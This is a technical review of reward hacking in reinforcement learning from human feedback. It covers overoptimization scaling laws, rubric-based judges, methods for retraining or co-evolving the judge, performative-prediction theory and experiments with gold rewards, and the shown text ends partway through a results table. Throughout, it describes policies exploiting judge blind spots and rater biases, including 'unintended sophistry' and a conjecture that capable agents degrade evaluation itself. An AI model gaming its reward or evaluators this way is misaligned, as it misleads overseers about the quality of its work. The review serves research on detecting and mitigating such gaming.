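# Co-Training Reward Models and Policies in Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning

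## How a learned judge gets gamed, and three ways to update it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring each of its responses and shifting it toward the kinds that score well. For maths problems and code, a short program can produce the score by checking the answer against a known one or by running tests. Essays, medical advice, summaries and most conversation can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model, the judge, to score them. The judge's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want.

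A learned judge makes mistakes, and training favors high scores even when they come from those mistakes. Over a long run, the policy finds kinds of responses that the judge overrates, so its scores rise while its responses stay the same or get worse. This is reward hacking, and developers can respond by updating the judge during training. It is still unsettled whether updating ends the hacking, delays it, or shifts it to another weakness.

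### A question no program can grade

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 20,000 medical questions for *Rubrics as Rewards*. One describes a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic (pH 7.05) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (40 mEq/L) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the whole deficit quickly can harm the patient.

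A program could check whether a response contains the number 150, but not whether it explains why the dose is so far below 780 or goes on to say something dangerous. A doctor could judge both, but the policy in this study wrote 16 responses to every question, more than any team of doctors could read, so a learned judge has to evaluate them.

### The standard training loop

The usual recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Human contractors first write example responses, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, the starting point for the later steps.

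The reference policy then writes several responses to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt, since one ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Two labelers agreed on a pair only about 73% of the time, so the data are quite noisy.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a judge that gives each response a single number. They use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

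P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores one point higher, people are expected to prefer it about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model's weights until these probabilities match the human choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

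Finally the policy trains against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The policy does not receive the raw score. It receives

R(x, y) − λ log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability of that response under the policy in training, and π_ref(y|x) its probability under the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty therefore charges the policy for distance, at a rate that λ sets. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit exploitation of the reward model. In practice the charge can be tiny: Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set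 λ at 0.001 and suspected that they could have left it out.

This loop collects human judgments before policy optimization begins, and the judge stays frozen afterward. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the last two stages with comparisons of the newest policy's outputs, though most of their own comparisons used outputs from policies trained only by imitation.

### Rubrics and group-relative rewards

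Much recent open-ended training replaces the single opaque number with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. One model, the rubric generator, writes the list, and another, the criterion checker, decides whether a response meets each item. The bicarbonate question has seven items. Using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq over four hours are essential, showing the arithmetic is important, and one "pitfall" item concerns the danger of overcorrection. The checker returns c = 1 for an item that the response meets and c = 0 otherwise, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

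r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Gunjal and colleagues weight essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. A response that misses only one important item, the explanation of why the first dose is partial, scores 4.6 out of 5.3, or 0.87. Showing a judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating worked somewhat better in their tests.

A rubric makes the score easier to inspect, but a policy can still game it in two ways. The checker may give credit for an item that the response mentions only vaguely. The rubric may also be incomplete. A response that meets all seven items and then adds bad advice about another drug still scores 1, because no item covers that advice.

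Gunjal and colleagues trained their policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, and computes an advantage for each:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

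Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so it usually needs many samples per prompt, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Shao and colleagues drew 64.

Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a small quirk in the judge can push the policy as hard as a large difference in quality. If four responses score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the best one gets an advantage of 1.73. It gets the same advantage if the scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Small quirks are more likely to have this effect late in training, when the responses to a prompt have grown alike. If all four scores are equal, the prompt contributes nothing.

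### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how policies game reward models. Asking people to re-rate a policy throughout training is expensive, so the team replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each smaller model, recording both that model's score and the gold reward.

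The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed too, reached a peak and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α controls the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak in gold reward at d = exp(α/β − 1). At e times that distance (about 2.7 times), the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value. Researchers call training past the peak overoptimization.

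The curve has a slightly different form, d(α − βd), for best-of-n sampling, where the policy stays fixed and the judge picks the highest-scoring of n responses. Gao and colleagues chose that form from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so gold reward peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy five times larger did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty did not increase gold reward at a given KL distance and acted much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

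They linked the two constants to different kinds of error. α reflects the random noise in any judge's scores. Selecting for high scores selects partly for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy. β reflects the decline in gold reward, which comes mostly from responses unlike anything in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the judge learns to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy can keep lengthening its answers well after the extra words stop helping.

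Bai and colleagues had seen signs of this in a system trained on real human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. Early in training, both models gave the policy similar scores. Later, the model that the policy had not trained against gave it lower scores than the other did. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of data at the top of the range, because few labeled responses were as good, or as extreme, as those the policy now wrote. Some early policies answered any mildly sensitive question by recommending therapy. Refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and the labelers had picked the more harmful of two responses, which gave the judge little information about what an excellent one looks like.

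A frozen judge becomes less accurate as the policy trains. Its errors may be rare among the responses it learned from, but training moves the policy away from those responses and toward whatever the judge scores highest.

The gold model in the 2022 experiment is itself a learned scorer, so the curves measure the gap between the judge and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered their GPT-3-era policies too weak to manipulate a judge strategically, and they cautioned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same basic shape in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the same formula to them.

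A newer result says how far a given amount of label data can carry a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of gold rewards among responses, and p the fraction of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about a fraction p of those bear on the prompt at hand. With perfect information the policy could do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of log N. They then tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted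 the peak gain closely, and a straight line in M fitted badly.

With a frozen judge, more labels help, but each further gain takes many times more of them. The policy's allowed divergence from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the label count, since moving further invites overoptimization. However, Aouad and colleagues drew all their comparisons from the starting policy and left to future work the case where labels are collected on the policy's responses as it changes. Their experiments also used best-of-n selection and an idealized reweighting of responses instead of policy training.

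### Three ways to update the judge

Online refresh updates the judge between rounds of policy training, using new labels on responses from the current policy. Bai and colleagues proposed iterated online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They train the best policy they can, have crowdworkers compare its responses, mix these comparisons with the old ones, then train a new reward model and a new policy, and repeat. This helps because a policy trained for high scores writes high-scoring responses, and the judge has little data on those. Since reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons from several policy snapshots at once. Shao and colleagues tried a lighter variant in which they kept training the old reward model on fresh samples from the policy and mixed in 10% of older data. Online refresh needs new information from outside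 the training loop in every round.

In adversarial retraining, a person or an automated search looks for responses that the judge scores highly but that are bad by some other standard, and developers then train the judge to score them lower. They can do this before or during policy training. *RubricArmor* (2026), for instance, describes an adversarial procedure that repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning. The method depends on knowing that a particular response is bad despite its score. An attacker who deletes a crucial step from a good answer already knows this. In other cases, people or a stronger judge must supply the label, and a wrong label adds a new error to the judge. Each label is more useful than in online refresh because it targets a known weakness, but the judge improves only against the attacks that someone thought to try.

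Co-evolution trains judge and policy in one loop, each against the other's latest version, often without new human labels. The part that changes may be a reward model, a rubric generator or a larger scoring system. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), training switches between the policy and the rubric generator depending on how informative the rewards still are. *EvoRS* (2026) revises the reward system after failures in the policy's own responses. Co-evolution is risky because most of the information comes from inside the loop. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that judge and policy can settle on shared shortcuts unless something external constrains them.

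An anchor is an external reference, such as ranked answers, expert rubrics or human-written texts, that does not change with the policy. Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect of one kind of anchor, a reference answer used to write rubrics that then stay fixed. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria by physicians, policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for policies trained on rubrics written without one.

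The methods overlap. For example, the survey by Wang and colleagues describes APO, in which the reward model and policy play an alternating game without fresh human labels at every step. APO has the same aim as adversarial retraining but takes the form of co-evolution. A method's source of new information is usually a better guide to what it can fix than its name.

### Stopped, delayed or moved

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ask whether retraining the judge resolves overoptimization, "merely postpones" it, or lets it recur in different forms. The same question applies to all three update methods.

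Reward hacking has stopped if the gap between proxy and gold reward stays closed as the policy trains longer and moves further from its starting point. In the formula of Gao and colleagues, this would mean a β of zero, with gold reward still rising as d grows. An experiment can show this only for the amount of optimization it applied. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained policies against five frozen reward models at once, using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement among the five, and added a small KL penalty. They saw no overoptimization in runs of 3,000 steps, but did not test whether it would appear by 30,000.

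If the gap closes after an update but reopens later, the update has only delayed the hacking. In the formula, β has shrunk but not to zero, so the peak moves further out and the decline still follows. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, a modest improvement in the judge can postpone the decline well past the end of a short run, making the hacking look cured. Wolf and colleagues, for example, still found a little overoptimization after four rounds of retraining.

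Hacking has moved if the policy drops one exploit for another. It may shift between features, such as from long answers to confident ones, or between components of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. A stronger criterion checker made fewer mistakes on individual items, but the policy could still exploit what the rubric left out. On a medical task, frontier models given the rubric favored the trained policy over its starting point on 85.8% of prompts, while the same class of models without the rubric favored the starting point on 78.4%.

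An exploit that moves when the judge is updated is the hardest outcome to detect outside the laboratory. In experiments with a gold reward, the overall gap between the judge's scores and the gold reward still reveals it. Ordinary training has no gold reward, and developers who test the updated judge on the old exploit will find that exploit fixed. They need a measure of quality that played no part in the update, such as fresh human comparisons or judges that never see the rubric.

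## What theory says about retraining a judge

Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the new labels expose, so it matters where a judge's mistakes come from.

### Coverage error and shared error

Write J for the judge's score of a response, L for the score that the labelers (people or a larger model) would give it on average, and Q for its true quality. The judge's error splits into two parts:

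J − Q = (J − L) + (L − Q)

J − L is coverage error. The judge was trained on responses from an earlier policy and must extrapolate to those from the current one. L − Q is shared error. The labelers misrate the response, and a judge trained on their labels misrates it in the same way.

Fresh labels on the current policy's responses reduce coverage error because they replace the judge's predictions with the labelers' verdicts. They don't reduce shared error, since each new label is another sample of L. Online refresh therefore moves the judge toward L but not beyond it.

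*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to a judge that cannot match the labelers on every response. Training fits such a judge to the responses in its data, and once the policy's responses have changed, other parameters would fit better. More labels on the starting policy's responses therefore do not always fix coverage error, and even an unlimited number may not lead to the best policy.

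Shared error is common. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of raters who struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one, so the judge gives too much weight to pleasing the user. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment on "unintended sophistry" in which a model learned to exploit its human raters' biases, so its answers looked better to them than they were. If an AI labeler replaces the people, the judge's reward inherits that model's blind spots instead, as the survey by Wang and colleagues notes.

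Experiments that use a gold model as both the labeler and the standard of truth contain no shared error, so they show the best case for refreshing the judge.

### A worked example

Suppose responses differ in substance, length and confident tone, each measured as a change from the starting policy's responses. Each unit of substance adds 1 to true quality, and each unit of length or confident tone subtracts 0.5, so the true weights are (1, −0.5, −0.5).

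The first judge has weights (1, 0.8, 0.6). The 0.8 on length could arise because the starting policy's answers were mostly too short, so longer ones tended to win. The labelers' own weights are (1, −0.5, 0.6), because they dislike padding when they see it but mistake confidence for competence.

The policy maximizes its score minus half the squared size of its change, a simple stand-in for the KL penalty. If the judge's weights are j and the policy's change is x, the policy maximizes j·x − ½|x|². The derivative is j − x, so the best change is x = j. The table gives the resulting scores without the penalty.

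| Policy trained against | Its change (substance, length, tone) | Judge's score | Labelers' score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | (1, 0.8, 0.6) | 2.00 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Judge after one refresh | (1, −0.5, 0.6) | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| Judge after more refreshes | (1, −0.5, 0.6) | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| Perfect judge | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

The refresh works as intended on length. Labelers now see padded answers and mark them down, the judge learns the labelers' weights, and true value rises from 0.30 to 0.95. This assumes that the new comparisons vary enough in each feature to determine its weight. A second refresh with the same labelers changes nothing, because the judge already scores responses exactly as they would. The remaining shortfall of 0.55 comes entirely from tone. The labelers' weight on tone is 1.1 too high, and each unit of excess lowers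 true value by 0.5.

The judge and the labelers now agree perfectly, so a developer who compared them would conclude that the hacking had stopped. The labelers even score the flawed policy higher (1.61) than the ideal one (0.95). Only outside information about tone, such as an expert's fact-check, could reveal the problem. More optimization pressure also increases the loss. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the policy moves ten times as far and the loss grows from 0.55 to 5.5.

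### When repeated retraining settles

The example settles after one refresh, but this is not guaranteed in general. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which retraining settles when a model changes the data it is meant to predict. In its running example, loan applicants adjust things like their number of open credit lines to look safer to a bank's credit scorer, the bank retrains the scorer on the new applicants, and the applicants adjust again. Wolf and colleagues pointed out that iterated training of a judge fits this description, with the policy in the applicants' place.

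Let θ be the judge's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of labeled responses once a policy has trained against that judge. Each retraining picks

θ_next = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ_now)

A judge is performatively stable if retraining on its own D(θ) gives back the same θ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable point, from any start, under three conditions:

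- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some amount c in every direction.
- The loss is smooth. Its gradient changes by at most s for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- The distribution is not too sensitive. When θ moves by one unit, D(θ) moves by at most ε, measured by the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and ε is smaller than c/s.

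The proof shows that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εs/c. If εs/c is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable point at least a thousandfold. Convergence is not guaranteed if εs/c is 1 or more, or if either of the other conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues constructed counterexamples for each case.

Their simplest example of instability has one parameter between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 whenever the parameter is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining switches the parameter between 1 and 0 forever. A judge's preference for length could alternate in the same way. If the judge rewards long answers, the policy pads its answers. New labels then teach the judge to reward short answers, the policy cuts all its answers short, and the next labels reverse the judge again.

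In the finite-sample version of this result, the number of samples needed per round grows as 1/(εδ) raised to the power m, where δ is the precision sought and m is the dimension of the data. With εδ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies that number by ten. Data like text has so many dimensions that a developer can't use this bound to decide how many labels to buy.

### Which conditions fail for language models

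The sensitivity condition most clearly fails. Wolf and colleagues note that it generally does not hold, because small changes in a reward model can produce large changes in a policy trained with PPO. *The Policy Cliff* goes further and argues that optimizing a misspecified reward can make the policy jump discontinuously.

A KL penalty smooths the jump, though not by much at the usual settings. The policy that maximizes score minus λ times the KL divergence is π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/λ). If the judge raises one response's score by 0.1 relative to another's, the odds of the first over the second grow by a factor of e^(0.1/λ). Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, report that InstructGPT worked best with λ around 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02 the odds rise about 150-fold, and at 0.01 about 22,000-fold. Real training stops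 well short of this optimum, which makes the jump smaller.

Strong convexity fails too, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the distribution depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. Even then, the Bradley-Terry loss flattens as the judge's predictions become more confident. Its curvature in the score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one option is preferred, so it falls from 0.25 at even odds to about 0.01 at 99%.

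The theorem also assumes that D(θ) depends only on the current judge, so that the same judge always leads to the same responses. This is roughly true if every round restarts the policy from the reference policy. If each round continues from the last policy, the responses also depend on every earlier judge, and the theorem no longer applies.

Retraining may still settle when these conditions fail, but nobody has proved that it does. The conditions suggest strengthening the KL penalty, which lowers the sensitivity, and putting a quadratic penalty on the judge's parameters, which adds curvature.

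### A stable judge can be a bad one

Even when retraining settles, it can settle on the worst available model, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows with a constructed problem. A one-parameter version with c = s = 1 and ε = 0.75 shows how. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the data respond with z = 0.75θ, and let the loss be −θz + ½θ². Retraining sets θ to the current z, which minimizes the loss on the current data, so θ shrinks by a quarter each round, from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and so on toward 0. But once the data have responded, the model's loss is −0.25θ², which rises every round, from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and so on toward 0, the highest value possible.

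Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas sound right only inside it. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable points lie close to the best ones when the loss responds weakly to the data and ε is small, but in this problem their bound on that distance is larger than the whole range of θ. The practical obstacle is that data from one deployed model generally give no information about how another would perform once deployed, as the later overview *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out.

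The framework has another limit when applied to judges. Its "best" model is the one with the lowest prediction loss after the data shift in response to it, and the objective doesn't include true quality. A judge can therefore reach a low loss by steering the policy toward responses that are easy to rank. In a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues, the best predictor is overconfident because its forecasts make the coin more lopsided. In the worked example, the refreshed judge is stable and predicts the labelers as well as any judge could, but the policy is still 0.55 short.

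A developer who wants to do better has to anticipate the policy's response instead of reacting to it. This makes the problem bilevel, with the policy's training nested inside the judge's. DynamicRubric, which trains judge and policy together, also has a bilevel objective. Judges that learn to tell the policy's writing from human writing have their own equilibrium, at which they can only guess which is which.

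### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang make a broader claim, that any optimized agent under any finite evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers who shift effort toward the tasks that their employer can measure. There are five axioms:

1. Quality has several dimensions, N of them.
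2. The evaluation covers only K dimensions, fewer than N.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. For an agent with tools, the dimensions of quality include interactions between pairs of tools, so N grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

Wang and Huang also assume that the agent acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. The weight on a covered dimension mixes the judge's reward with the true weight, while the weight on an uncovered dimension is only the share of the true weight that the agent has internalized. From the first four axioms, they prove that the agent puts no more effort into uncovered dimensions than would be ideal, and usually less, and that total quality falls short of the best achievable.

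Suppose a task has two equally important dimensions, quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and an agent weighs the evaluation and the true goal equally. If the judge covers only one dimension, with the correct weight, the agent's weights on the two dimensions are 1 and 0.5, so it splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50. Total quality is then 1.34 instead of 1.41, a loss of about 5%. The theorem guarantees a loss, but not that the loss is large.

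Given the fifth axiom, coverage provably shrinks toward zero as the number of tools grows, unless evaluation effort grows with the square of that number. If half of all tool pairs interact and developers write three criteria per tool, ten tools have 30 criteria to cover about 33 dimensions, while a hundred tools have 300 criteria to cover about 2,600.

The proof is sound, but the second axiom is stronger than it seems. The model requires some dimensions to earn no reward at all, not just a narrow signal from the judge. Wang and Huang argue that a judge with a single score covers one dimension, but that score can depend on all N dimensions, and it would distort nothing if its weights were proportional to the true ones. The perfect judge in the worked example outputs one number and reaches 1.50. The conclusion that distortion is inevitable therefore depends on a premise about real judges, that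 some part of quality always goes unscored or misweighted. This premise is very plausible, particularly for rubrics, where anything that no item mentions earns nothing.

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given, but Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort degrading the evaluation itself by producing work that the judge finds harder to assess. Better evaluation gives better results below that level, but above it the agent may erode coverage faster than developers can add it, and a more capable agent could leave them worse off. They acknowledge that this is unproved. The argument assumes that effective coverage never rises with capability and relies on a monotonicity condition that they have not verified in general.

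### What happens when the criteria change every round

Wang and Huang argue that their theorem still applies to systems that rewrite their rubrics during training, because it needs only incomplete coverage at any given moment. That is correct for each round taken alone. But these systems leave no dimension uncovered for long, so whether the result holds over a whole run depends on how fast the policy adapts.

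If the judge in the two-dimensional example favors each dimension in turn, a policy that adapts fully within each round splits its effort 80 to 20, then 20 to 80, and so on. Quality is 1.34 in every round, so retraining the judge moves the hacking from one dimension to the other without reducing it. The finished policy keeps whatever distortion the last judge left.

If the policy learns slowly compared with how fast the judge switches, it responds to the average reward. That average is the same on both dimensions, so the policy splits its effort evenly and reaches 1.41, the best possible. The distortion disappears even though the judge never covers more than half of quality at once. Unpredictable audits work on the same principle.

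The theorem thus still holds under changing criteria when the policy catches up with each new judge before the next arrives, or when a dimension is missing from every version of the judge. If there were a third equally important dimension outside the rotation, the slow policy would give it 18% of its effort instead of one third. Changing the criteria helps with dimensions that some rubric eventually covers, but blind spots common to every rubric remain as shared error.

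### Good enough to keep improving

A developer can accept all of this and still keep retraining the judge. For true quality to keep rising, the judge only has to stay accurate enough near the responses the policy can currently produce. It can be wrong elsewhere and never converge. In the worked example, quality tripled while the policy kept exploiting the labelers' preference for confident responses.

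*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty. It shows that a policy falls short of the best one by at most the amount the judge underrates the best policy's responses plus the amount it overrates the current policy's. Errors on other responses don't affect this bound. Collecting labels as the policy improves concentrates them on these two sets of responses.

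Their online algorithm fits a reward model to all comparisons so far and computes the best policy for it. It then compares that policy's responses with those of a second policy, chosen to differ where the reward model is most uncertain. The algorithm gets within a distance a of the best policy after a number of comparisons that grows as d²/a², where d is the number of features in the reward, so halving a quadruples this number. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the allowed size of the reward's weights.

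The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the algorithm can compute the best policy for any reward model exactly, and that it can measure its own uncertainty, which Xiong and colleagues call an open problem for neural networks. The most important assumption is that labels follow a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward, which means labelers can be noisy but not biased. Since this assumes shared error is zero, the theorem shows only that refreshing can remove coverage error with a predictable number of labels. In the worked example, it would imply convergence to the labelers' weights and a true value of 0.95.

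Later work drops the deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that refitting the reward model and sampling from the policy it implies is enough. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, strengthen the result by showing that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as a power of log T. This is because the KL penalty keeps every policy near the reference policy, so labels on old policies' responses remain informative about new ones, which is close to the developer's intuition.

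However, the guarantee weakens rapidly as the penalty shrinks, because their bound includes a factor of e^(2/λ) for scores between 0 and 1. With InstructGPT's λ of 0.01 to 0.02, that factor lies between 10^43 and 10^87, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. In a small simulation with three prompts and three responses, greedy refitting did better under strong and moderate penalties, but an algorithm with an exploration bonus overtook it as the penalty weakened. The theory covers policies that stay close to the starting policy, but practical training often lets them move further away.

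Li and Yan show that choosing comparisons badly can leave even coverage error in place. One of their examples has three possible responses, one good and two bad, and an algorithm that favors responses whose value is uncertain. The algorithm ends up comparing the two bad responses with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best for a number of rounds exponential in 1/λ. Always comparing against a fixed, weak reference policy can also fail, because the new response nearly always wins and the label carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare the current policy's response with the previous policy's, and they prove a bound for this method that is polynomial in every parameter, though only for a finite list of responses to a single prompt. Bai and colleagues do something fairly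 similar when they draw comparisons from several snapshots of the policy.

If labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a judge that assigns one number to each response cannot match all three preferences, however many labels it is trained on. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to such cycles by treating training as a game between policies.

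The strength of the reply depends on how large the shared error is and whether it stays constant. In the worked example, refreshing beats keeping the first judge if the labelers' weight on confident tone is below 1.9, and the refreshed policy beats the starting policy if that weight is below 2.5. The example's weight of 0.6 is well below both. But if more capable policies write answers that are harder to assess, as Wang and Huang conjecture, the weight would rise from round to round. Refreshing would then pass the labelers' growing error on to the policy, and judge and labelers would still agree as the policy got worse.

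## Experiments where the true score is known

In theory, refreshing a judge removes coverage error but not shared error. Experiments test how much of the gap this closes in practice, and for how long. Most of them resemble that of Gao and colleagues, except that researchers keep updating the judge while the policy trains. A large model, or an exact rule such as a video game's score, both labels the policy's responses and measures their true quality.

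### What a simulated labeler leaves out

In this design, the simulated labeler's verdict is true by definition, so shared error is zero. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives four reasons a policy trained on a learned reward may do badly. The judge may have failed to fit its labels, the policy may have failed to maximize the judge's score, the labelers may have made mistakes, or the labelers may have wanted something other than the true score. A simulated labeler rules out the last two.

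Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with two kinds of labeler, so they could compare the results. A program compared short clips of play by the points scored in them, and human contractors compared clips by eye. The contractors mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games. Their preferences mattered more than their mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

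Collecting fresh human labels throughout these runs did not correct either habit, because the labels caused both. The experiments with large language models below have no condition with human labelers, so they can't reveal errors of this kind. Two of them use a labeler trained on human preferences, but they treat its judgments as the true score, so its mistakes about those preferences count as correct.

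### Freezing the judge in video games

The practice of updating the reward model while the policy trains goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, collecting new comparisons as the agents learned. They also used a simulated labeler to test which parts of the method mattered, removing one at a time. One version collected all its comparisons at the start of training.

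That version did poorly because the agent moved on to situations that the early clips did not contain. The judge had captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part produced strange behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers need to interleave human feedback with reinforcement learning.

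Ibarz and colleagues normally trained the reward model on 6,800 labels, 500 collected before reinforcement learning began and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play. In a harder test, they took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though its own was fully trained from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward model's reward climbed dramatically while the game score plummeted.

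This frozen reward model had learned from labels on an entire run, including the play of a strong agent. But those labels covered only the situations that one agent had encountered, and a new agent took a different route and reached loopholes the old one never had. A reward model's accuracy is therefore specific to the history of the policy it was trained with, and a developer can't count on a well-trained reward model to stay accurate when reusing it on a fresh policy.

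Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the judge was frozen. With online labels, the game score still dropped temporarily while the judge's reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The agent repeatedly found exploits, but once these were common enough to appear in the clips, the next labels lowered the reward for them. The delay before this correction depended on how often labels arrived. The simulated labeler answered after every 100,000 steps, while the contractors' labels came in about every six hours, or roughly 1.2 million steps.

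An Atari exploit is fairly easy to catch because a labeler can see within two seconds that the agent is achieving nothing. Exploits are harder to catch in language, where a poor response has more ways to look good.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the whole training loop on a language model. The policy had 410 million parameters, the judges had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model that labeled the data had 7 billion. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better one, and a judge trained on those choices. The policy then trained on the judge for 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL penalty of only 0.0001, which did little to keep it from going wrong. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored its responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the judge and the gold model. They used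 eight random seeds per method, except for one configuration that got four.

Anyone who repeats the loop has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues varied three such decisions.

| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the judge | The latest round's; all rounds' pooled; an equal sample from each round | Pooling all labels did best |
| Which judge scores the policy | The latest; the mean of all judges; the lowest score among them; one judge with averaged weights | Little difference with 70M judges; combining judges helped more at 160M |
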